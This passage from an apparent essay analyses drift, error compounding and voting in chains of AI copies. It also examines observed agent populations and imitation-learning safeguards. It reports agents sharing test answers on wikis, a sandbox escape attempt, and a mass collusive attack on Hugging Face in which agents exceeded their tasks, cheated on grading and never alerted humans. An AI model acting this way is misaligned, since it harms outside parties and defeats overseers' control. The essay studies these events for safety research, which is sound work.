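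So conversations can get stuck without assistant training, but this set-up encouraged it. Each model received only its partner's last message, of at most 50 tokens, so it had no record of earlier repetition. The researchers also used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier than the model's training on human text would. A faithful imitator would use a temperature of 1. It is hard to say how much of the looping comes from imitation itself without a test that removes both limits, or the same test on the models' chat versions.

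Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned chat versions on single messages. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions as an assistant. They collected about 4,200 points in real conversations where a person had written the next message, and had each model write eight possible messages for each point. The conversations included Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and dialogues about tasks such as booking travel.

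The base models resembled people more closely than the instruction-tuned models did, and produced more varied messages. They predicted human messages about as well as their own, while the instruction-tuned models predicted their own messages very well and human messages much less well. So a chat model asked to act as a person is already a poor imitator in its first message, before a partner's replies can affect it.

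This doesn't mean that base models are accurate enough for an imitation guarantee. The KL divergence used earlier to compare the two offices depends on how unpredictable human messages are to other humans in the same position. Kang and colleagues measured how predictable the messages were to the models, which isn't enough to calculate it. They also found that base models sometimes went off topic, and warn that these models may lose track of a person's aims over a long conversation.

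Their remedy was to have a base model write several messages and an instruction-tuned model choose among them. This gave the best overall results in their tests. However, a long conversation could still drift towards the kinds of messages the instruction-tuned model tends to select, even though the base model writes all of them.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes another comparison with real users. Anthropic took transcripts of people using its coding tool and had a model rewrite the users' messages from summaries. The same model then had to tell the real transcripts from the imitations. More capable models did this better, even though the imitations also came from more capable models, because detection improved faster than imitation. A capable imitator might therefore realize that its partner is a machine, however hard the partner tries to sound human, and the clerk's archive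 contains few examples of that situation.

Both comparisons with real people cover only single messages or the user's side of a conversation. The missing experiment would have pairs of people, pairs of base models and pairs of chat models debate the same topics for the same number of turns. If only the chat models drifted into empty agreement, assistant training would be the likely cause. If the base models also did but the people didn't, that would suggest the cause was imitation. If all three did, that would suggest it was the debate setup.

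A rough comparison with people might take little work. Ko and Geiping's prompt placed the models in an online discussion forum, and researchers could apply the same measurements to long arguments between two people on real forums. However, people can leave a forum whenever they like, so those who stay for twenty messages are probably unusually stubborn.

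## Errors in long chains of calls between copies

Much of the work in an office of copies would be done through chains of calls rather than conversation. One copy of the clerk would read an invoice, another would match it to an order, and another would schedule the payment, each acting on what the previous copy passed along. A copy might make an outright mistake, such as typing $1,900 instead of $9,100, that makes every later figure wrong. The chain can also drift, with the content or style of the messages changing a little at each step although no single step looks wrong.

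### What voting fixes

Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. A chain of n calls then succeeds with probability 0.999^n, which is about 37% for 1,000 calls and about 0.0045%, or one chain in 22,000, for 10,000 calls.

The usual remedy is to have three copies do each step and go with the majority. In the worst case, where wrong copies always agree with each other, the vote fails if at least two of the three are wrong:

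3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

The chance that 10,000 such votes all come out right is (1 − 0.000003)^10,000, or about 97%.

Now suppose all three copies share a tenth of the mistakes, so that when one copy makes such a mistake, the others do too. Shared mistakes then occur in 0.01% of calls, and voting can't catch them. They alone reduce the chance of success to 0.9999^10,000, or 36.8%. The other mistakes, at 0.09% per copy, spoil about 3 × 0.0009² = 0.0000024 of the votes, which lowers the result to about 36%. Even a thousand copies per step couldn't raise the chance of success above 36.8%.

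| Calls in the chain | One copy per step | Three copies, independent mistakes | Three copies, a tenth of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% | 36% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 74% | 0.004% |

Shared mistakes are likely in a monoculture because copies that read the same message differ only by chance. Slips such as a mistyped digit happen by chance, so another copy will probably get the digit right, but every copy shares the clerk's mistaken beliefs. If the clerk has always thought that "payment within 30 days" means working days, all three copies will work out the same wrong date. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) models this as a hidden bias that, when active, makes many agents give the same wrong answer. The paper attributes such biases to shared training, prompts that anchor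 the agents, and the agents' influence on each other.

The clerk's mistake about dates resembles the mistakes Wu and Xiao (2026) studied in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. They asked language models about passages from sources that give familiar words a special meaning, as contracts often do. Without the definition, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither the repetition nor the models' stated confidence reliably revealed the mistake. Supplying the definition fixed most errors on artificial questions but only about half of those on real contracts. So agreement among ten copies about what a contract means may be weak evidence that they are right.

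### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well voting prevents errors in a long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

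Their system makes a separate call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the transcript. It returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next call.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

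1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of 0.1%, the system would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time with a required lead of two votes and about 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

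The researchers also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they contributed to shared mistakes. Without the filter, the first two answers to a step were both wrong much more often than if their errors had been independent.

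One step needed 18 votes, more than any other. In both wrong answers that the paper prints for this step, the model read the disks on one peg from the wrong end and so moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. But the two answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 random steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the mistakes were independent. If the error rate were 0.1% and a tenth of the mistakes were shared, only one step would be expected to be wrong both times, and there would be none about 37% of the time. The full run is much better evidence, because under the same assumptions it would have had about 100 shared mistakes, yet no wrong answer won a vote. A monoculture can therefore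 be very reliable when its members' mistakes are mostly random.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

These calculations treat the error rate as constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the rate often rises as a task goes on. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the first models they tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

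To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Very large models lost almost no accuracy when a long history was correct. All the models, including the very large ones, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

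A system trained to predict text tends to repeat the kinds of errors already in its context. A transcript full of wrong sums probably comes from somebody who is bad at sums, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Each error makes another more likely, as with the imitator that brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking. Errors can also spread between copies, because the next copy reads the same thread.

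Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the models may have worked out each new turn without looking back at earlier ones. If the first explanation is right, a pure imitator would not benefit, since it has had no reinforcement learning. Hiding old turns helped the models that didn't reason first, which suggests another advantage of the Hanoi system, whose calls never see old turns.

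Voting helped only slightly in the running-total task, probably partly because every voter used the same flawed history. Also, in the harder version, with two words per turn, a model that answered directly was usually wrong, and voting can't correct an answer that most voters get wrong.

Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the history lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The errors in the new attempts were similar in structure to those in the earlier ones. The effect remained even when a model was told that the earlier attempt was wrong, or correctly identified it as wrong by checking it.

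Models sometimes recover from errors. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of correct reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. With a simpler scoring method, the last figure was 43%, so the recovery rate is uncertain.

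Recovery is also hard to teach with made-up examples. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to spot and fix artificial mistakes. This brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks, because the models' own mistakes differed from the artificial ones, and a model that noticed its mistake often repeated it. The result supports the idea behind DAgger, that an imitator should learn corrections from threads it has produced itself.

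### Drift depends on recovery

For drift, a model with two states is more useful than one in which the first mistake is fatal. Let each message be either normal or off-pattern, where an off-pattern message might flatter its reader or discuss something nobody asked about. After a normal message, the next is off-pattern with probability a. After an off-pattern message, the next is normal with probability b. Like the pairs of models that moved between disagreement and agreement, such a chain settles at a fixed long-run share, here the share x of off-pattern messages:

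x = a / (a + b).

With a = 1% and b = 20%, about 5% of messages are off-pattern. If b falls to 0.1%, the share rises to about 91%. The copies leave the normal state no more often than before, but each off-pattern spell lasts 1,000 messages on average instead of five.

Only the ratio of the departure rate a to the recovery rate b matters, so making recovery ten times more likely helps exactly as much as making departures ten times less likely. When b is 0.1%, cutting a from 1% to 0.1% still leaves half of all messages off-pattern.

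Short tests can easily miss the difference between easy and hard recovery. If a thread starts normally, the chance that its tenth message is off-pattern is about 4% when recovery is easy and 10% when it is hard. By the 500th message, the chances are 5% and 90%. In real chains, the chance of recovery, b, may also fall the longer the chain stays off-pattern, since each off-pattern message gives the next copy one more to imitate.

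Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, gives an example of poor recovery. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely got out. The loops were not clearly related to how full the context window was, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

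### Telephone games

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured drift over chains of 50 calls. The first call in each chain received a human-written text, and every later call received only the previous call's output. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each instruction, the researchers ran five chains from each of 20 texts with each of six chat models. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty.

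To estimate where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial.

If s lies between −1 and 1, applying this formula repeatedly leads to I / (1 − s). They call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. For example, with I = 200 characters and s = 0.5, a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after 50 steps and 550 after 100, and would approach 400.

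Attraction was strongest when models were told to continue a text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to near zero. Results after one step did not reliably predict later results. When models were told to take inspiration from a text, a Mistral model's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine steps.

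"Strength" measures how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value, which is not quite the same as convergence. If every chain ended at a random value unrelated to its start, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, the same as for a perfect attractor. A single estimated position can also be misleading. The positivity of texts from the two Llama models ended up in two clusters, and a position between them might describe hardly any of the texts.

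Perez and colleagues also compared two of the chat models with their base versions. The base models had attractors too, so assistant training can't be the only cause, though it moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. It is less clear whether people would drift in the same way. Perez and colleagues cite Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who found human-like biases, such as gender stereotypes, in chains of language models, but their own paper includes no human chains that start from the same 20 texts.

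*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model always picks the most likely next word, chains of paraphrases or translations usually end in a fixed text or a short cycle. A faithful imitator picks words at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, so it should get stuck less often. But drift without repetition is harder to notice. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which people read texts that had passed through 100 AI steps, warns that readers may miss the changes or even prefer the result.

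### Why chains forget what they started with

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result that explains some of this drift. Each of their Bayesian learners starts with a prior probability p(h) for every hypothesis h. After seeing data d, it updates these to posterior probabilities proportional to p(d | h) p(h). It then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks h approaches the prior p(h), whatever data the first learner saw.

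The proof starts by showing that the prior reproduces itself. If one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h), then the data it produces has the distribution p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) p(h). The next learner draws its hypothesis h′ from p(h′ | d), so the probability of h′ is

Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = Σ_d p(h′, d) = p(h′).

Each learner's hypothesis depends only on the previous learner's, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period, then the prior is the only distribution that stays the same from one learner to the next, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

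For example, suppose copies of the clerk need to know whether a firm queries late invoices or simply pays them. Before seeing any evidence, they think it 80% likely that the firm queries them, but in fact it pays them. Each copy sees one example, which reflects the policy behind it 90% of the time, and then passes on one example of its own. The first copy has a 37% chance of concluding that the firm queries late invoices. The fifth has a 77% chance, close to the limit of 80%. By then, the firm's real policy has almost no effect on what the copies believe.

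The result depends on learners sampling from the posterior. If each copy always chose the more likely policy, the same chain would settle at 50%. If the examples were only 70% reliable, every copy would decide that the firm queries late invoices. A faithful imitator also samples, so the theorem applies better to it than to a chat model that favors the most likely words. But it applies only loosely, because neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out.

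Chains can lose information quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model by Rafferty and colleagues in which a chain with n possible languages stops learning anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) summarizes research by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy collapsed within five stages when AI agents delegated work from one to the next.

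For a copy of the clerk, the prior is roughly what she would assume about an invoice before reading it. A long chain could therefore end in messages that sound just like her but have lost the facts of the case. Perfect copying would not prevent this, because a chain of people would lose them too. Psychologists have used chains of human learners to measure what people expect about categories, causes and everyday quantities. The remedy is to change what each copy sees. The theorem assumes that each learner sees only what the previous one produced, so it no longer applies if every copy can also read the original invoice.

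### People in relays

Ought, an organization that studied whether people can solve hard problems in small, separate pieces, tried something close to a chain of calls between short-lived copies. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a short exploratory project in which participants took turns working on a task for ten minutes each, guided only by what earlier participants had left.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes groups attempting math problems, which they did not find easy. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could program that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems may not have had such self-contained pieces.

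The organizers drew no firm conclusion, since the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. To show that the relay itself caused the difficulty, they would have needed similar people to solve the same problems alone in the same total time. So the experiment only weakly supports Yudkowsky's worry about copies that live for a day.

Chains of people did better in another experiment, by Tessler and colleagues (2021), whose method *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) adapts for language models. Chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, and each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved at nearly the same rate as individuals with unlimited lives, probably because players could test the advice they received by playing. Someone with ten minutes and a half-finished calculation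 may have to trust the earlier work. The chains were also much shorter than those in an office of copies.

### From puzzles to judgement

The Hanoi system was reliable partly because each step had a single right answer, which the model nearly always found. Many of the clerk's decisions are different. Suppose a borderline expense claim should be refused, but each copy has a 60% chance of approving it. A single copy is right 40% of the time. By the formula above, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers this to 23%.

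Votes are also harder to count when the task requires judgement. Two moves in a puzzle either match or don't, but two careful letters to a supplier will never match word for word. Another copy has to decide whether the letters agree, and it may share the blind spots of the copies that wrote them. Discarding long answers is risky too, because a long answer about a disputed invoice may show care instead of confusion.

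Unlike a summary of a negotiation, a puzzle position also contains everything the next call needs. *The Horizon Gap* describes how agents can lose their original safety rules when they shorten their notes to what is relevant to the task, because a rule may seem irrelevant until somebody breaks it.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the strategy, so they tested whether the agents could carry it out, not whether they could find it. In early experiments, they also had agents divide up the work themselves. The agents correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of the six-digit pairs, but these problems also have a single right answer.

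Studies of agents on more varied tasks suggest that execution is often not the main difficulty. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that most failures in long tasks start with errors in reasoning or planning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes failed runs and finds that 42% of faults, the largest group, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as false claims to have checked something. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled description of the task. Voting among the agents who did the work would not have helped, because none of them saw the real question.

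## Observed populations of deployed agents

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who would read what. During 2026, large numbers of AI agents also interacted in places that no researcher had set up for the purpose: a public forum, a few small wikis and a test environment inside OpenAI. All of these agents ran on language models, which are only partly human imitators. If they behaved differently from people, the cause may have been that the other participants were agents, but it may also have been their training, their instructions or the design of these places.

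### A forum for agents

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that most of its users have other work, such as assisting a person or writing code. The paper reproduces the forum's homepage, which lists more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those counts are right, close to half of the agents can't have written a post.

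*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit. Reddit users reply to each other and continue the exchange much more often, while most interaction on Moltbook goes one way. Posts within a Moltbook community are more alike than posts within a Reddit community, but Moltbook's communities are also harder to tell apart, and they became harder to distinguish over time. Moltbook did not grow to resemble early Reddit, so its being new probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

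This sameness would appear if agents were pulling each other towards a common attractor, but also if many owners gave their agents similar instructions. The one-way comments may also result from instructions. An agent programmed to comment on ten posts a day and never check for replies would behave the same way on a forum full of people.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. On average, a post in the top 10% had about 260 times as many upvotes as a post outside it. Agents may have copied each other's votes, or the site may have shown everyone the same few posts.

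Tone is even weaker evidence. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), another comparison with Reddit, cites earlier findings that agents on Moltbook write in an emotionally flat and socially detached way. It also cites research that found the same flatness in machine-written text generally, so the agents would probably have written that way to people too.

### People behind the posts

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts on Moltbook may come from people imitating agents, and that one person may control several agents. If somebody runs fifty accounts with the same instructions, their agreement is not evidence that agents influence each other.

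Posting rates can't show whether a person is directing an account. In the data for *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every 3.4 minutes around the clock. No person types that much, but a person could still have told the program what to post. The study did not verify that every account was non-human. It also had no human forum for comparison, which the paper describes as its most important gap in external validity. Without one, it is hard to tell which behaviors are specific to agents and which occur whenever anyone discusses AI news.

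*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from behavior that emerged among the agents. It covers only 14 days, during which the site had a security breach and a restart, and its author warns that errors may remain because the work was rushed. The Moltbook studies therefore show that the forum differs from Reddit, but they give little reason to attribute the difference to agents reading each other's posts.

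### Copying on a wiki

A few small German wikis provide a better record of mutual influence. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents taking timed tests discovered that they could edit the wikis and used them to pass questions and answers to other agents taking the same test. An agent's edits typically spanned two hours. It remembered nothing afterwards, so whatever it learned survived only on the wiki. This is close to the arrangement that worried Yudkowsky, in which short-lived copies know each other only through text.

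De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. The record shows what each agent could have seen before it wrote. When agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their messages, the chance that they picked an option was close to that option's share of what was in view. For example, a page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers. Usernames contained 4,128 pieces in total, such as "Agent" or "Scout", but only 256 distinct ones.

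For wording, De Marzo and colleagues considered pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, an agent writes A with probability

P(A | ρ) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ.

Here μ_A is the chance of writing A on a page that contains only B, and μ_B is the chance of writing B on a page that contains only A. Their sum averages 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits, such as capital letters.

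The formula implies that the first writer on a page has a lasting effect. On a page with n uses so far, the next use moves the expected share of A only s / (n + 1) of the way towards its long-run value, μ_A / s, where s = μ_A + μ_B. After 100 uses, these steps leave about 68% of the first writer's effect for a coined term and about 30% for a typographic habit. One agent can therefore set a convention for dozens of others that it never meets, which is why De Marzo and colleagues consider such a population easy to steer.

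Agents on the same page usually had the same task, which may explain some of the apparent copying. For example, a username containing "OECD" might come from the task instead of from an earlier username. Similar wording is harder to explain this way. In the 348 cases where the page and the recent edits favored different forms, the agent used the page's form 72% of the time. However, the record shows what agents could have read, but not whether they read it.

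The agents probably influenced each other strongly, but there is little sign that they did so in ways people don't. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the spread of name pieces with a model in which each piece is copied 93% of the time and otherwise invented. They report that the same model, with parameters in the same range, describes how first names go in and out of fashion among people. The obvious difference is speed, since about two of the agents' five most popular pieces changed every day.

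### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Agents from the same OpenAI infrastructure caused a much more serious incident a few weeks later. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

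The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote before acting. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model.

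Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% once one agent had confirmed a way in. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Others risked their own chance of passing to gather information for the group, and one wrote, "We should obey collective."

METR also had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

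| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents therefore had their own reason to join, even if they learned of the opportunity from others. An agent that joins because the attack looks useful might continue even if it saw others refuse, while one that joins to conform might stop.

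Much of the effort rested on the agents' shared, mistaken belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. METR believes there was no such check and that the agents already had what they needed to pass. They couldn't easily discover this, because scoring began only after an agent had finished, so they passed the mistake on through the board. By contrast, when one agent wrongly predicted the time of a system reset, others soon corrected it because they could all see that no reset had happened.

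Agents sometimes restrained each other. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent judged a peer's activity malicious and refused to take part. But such restraint was rare. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so, though some raised their concerns with the board instead.

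### Did the other agents cause it?

According to OpenAI's technical report, the message board took the models out of their typical training distribution, but the situation was not entirely new to them. During training, agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate, and the training had reinforced this. The internal model had also been in training while an earlier message board existed.

The agents also did not need to interact with each other to break rules. On May 8, an agent with an impossible task tried to break out of its restrictions to reach the internet, four days before the earliest message to other agents that OpenAI describes.

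The agents on the board were also far from a random sample. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. Many of the agents that read about the attack were already looking for a way to cheat, so the participation rate of over 90% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary agents would follow their peers.

In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

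*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) discusses the incident and argues that a population's behavior need not resemble anything its members were trained towards. In this case the behavior did partly resemble what the agents' training had rewarded, which included some forms of cheating and unauthorized communication. Most plausibly, the other agents contributed more to the scale and direction of the attack than to the willingness to break rules. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even one that ran for a very long time.

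The incident is hard to classify as copying error, coverage gap or human failure. People who share an impossible exam and a private channel might well swap answers, but far fewer would probably break into another company. If the agents behaved worse than people would have, the cause may be their reward-based training rather than a failure of imitation.

### Data that could separate the causes

Incidents become known because something went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often agents fail. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline to see whether current models would repeat them. Five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. At least two-thirds of the runs therefore avoided it, and such successes usually go unreported. The reports were also unreliable. Wang and colleagues had to correct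 76 of 253 incident records, and they found two more that conflicted with their own sources.

Their method could be used to test for peer influence. They ran each rebuilt incident alongside a control that lacked only the supposed cause, and the models did harm in at most 1% of control runs. Researchers could likewise keep the model, task, instructions and time limit fixed and change only whether other agents are present.

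| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Agents alone and agents among copies | Company changes what agents do |
| Agents among people and agents among copies | Copies have an effect that people don't |
| The same messages, labelled as coming from people or from copies | Agents respond to who the author seems to be, not only to the content |
| People and agents in the same arrangement | Agents depart from human behavior |

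Each of these comparisons would need many separate populations. Agents on a shared board affect each other, so 1,200 of them are closer to one observation than to 1,200. If a single early message had been different, hundreds of agents might have acted differently.

Two studies from November 2026 have parts of this design. *AI-human hybrid conversations* compares human threads, threads with AI personas and threads from Moltbook. Its Moltbook sample ranges from 148 posts with 5,881 comments about people and relationships to 38 posts with 402 comments about gaming. The Moltbook threads come from existing datasets, so the groups differ in more than who the agents interacted with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* uses planted records to study how agents pick up ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. It had no human participants, so it can't show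 whether people would pick them up as easily.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, but METR's data cover only those that used the board. OpenAI's existing records of agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board would give a rough idea of what lone agents do, although the agents that found it may already have been more inclined to break rules. A fairer comparison would be between agents from a single batch whose runs happened to end just before news of the breakthrough and those still running just after it.

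## Proposed safeguards and what they cost

Most proposed safeguards try to keep imitators closer to what real people would do, which doesn't help when real people would fail too. Proposals to change how the imitators interact are mostly informal.

### Asking a person when unsure

In the version of Michael Cohen's 2019 plan that keeps people on call, the imitator continues to learn while it works. It holds many candidate policies, each a guess at how the people behave, and weights them by how well they have predicted people's choices. Before each action, it estimates how much it would learn from a person's choice about which candidate is right. If this expected information gain is above a threshold, a person chooses the action and the imitator updates the weights. Otherwise it acts alone, following the weighted average of the candidates.

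The rule depends on the imitator's uncertainty about the person, not on how much her own decisions vary. If every candidate predicts that the clerk approves a certain kind of claim half the time, the imitator would learn nothing from watching her decide once more, so it picks at random, as she seems to. If instead half the weight is on candidates that always approve such claims and half on candidates that never do, one answer from her would show which half is right, so the imitator asks.

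To see what the rule guarantees, let w_k be the weight of candidate k, π_k(a) the probability that it gives to action a, and ξ(a) = Σ_k w_k π_k(a) the weighted average. If a person chooses a, Bayes' rule changes w_k to w_k π_k(a) / ξ(a). The information gain is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old. Averaged over the actions the imitator expects, it comes to

expected gain = Σ_k w_k KL(π_k‖ξ).

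No term in this sum is negative, so the term for the true policy can't exceed the total. Whenever the expected gain is at most e, therefore,

KL(π_true‖ξ) ≤ e / w_true.

With e = 0.001 and a weight of 0.1 on the true policy, the imitator differs from the person by at most 0.01 nats per message. That is ten times the difference in the earlier office example, so Pinsker's inequality would become uninformative after 200 messages instead of 2,000. The bound depends on a weight that nobody knows. If the true policy has a weight of one in a million, the same threshold allows a difference of 1,000 nats per message, and if the true policy isn't among the candidates, there is no bound.

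Nobody can calculate the expected gain exactly for a large neural network. Cohen thought approximating it would make the imitator less efficient but not less safe. That seems right only if the approximation errs towards asking. An imitator that underestimates the gain will act alone when it should have asked, so the bound no longer holds.

Even when it does hold, a difference of 0.01 nats allows a 1% chance of a message the clerk would never write.

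### Acting only where the candidates agree

The method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* deals with such messages by making the imitator deliberately cautious. Cohen and colleagues have it consider only the leading candidates and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person with the probability left over. For example, three candidates might disagree about an invoice as follows:

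| | Approve it | Query it | Pay it to a new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Candidate B | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Candidate C | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Imitator acting alone | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The imitator hands the decision to the clerk in the remaining 15% of cases. It never pays the new account by itself, because candidate A assigns that action zero probability.

A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every heavier candidate. A smaller α includes more candidates, which leads to more caution and more questions. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the leading group is at most α divided by its starting weight.

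While the true policy stays in the group, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the clerk would. If it asks her with probability θ, the total probability of any message is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she wrote everything. If θ is 1% for each of 100 messages, no event can become more than 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be if she wrote them all. The imitator also won't do anything she would never do, except in the unlikely case that the true policy has dropped out of the group. The same caution limits what a goal-seeking process hidden inside the imitator could do, and *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* emphasizes this use.

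Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions become rarer. The expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is finite, so θ can't stay above any fixed level forever. But θ can fall slowly. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

A test of the method used the travel agency with fussy clients and about half a million candidate policies, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Three in eight steps called for a restaurant recommendation, and the imitator asked about roughly 4% of those.

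The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the candidates in the test start with equal weight, the upper bound on the expected sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50, although a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The general bound on unlikely events must allow for runs in which the imitator asks much more than usual. With the same settings, that bound gives no information unless the event's probability under the human has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The proof shows that such an imitator can exist in principle, but developers would have to measure how often it asks.

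This safeguard also takes a lot of computation, because comparing candidates means running many models for every message. As Christiano pointed out about methods of this kind, efficient training tends to find one model that fits the data and run only that.

### Can other copies count as the environment?

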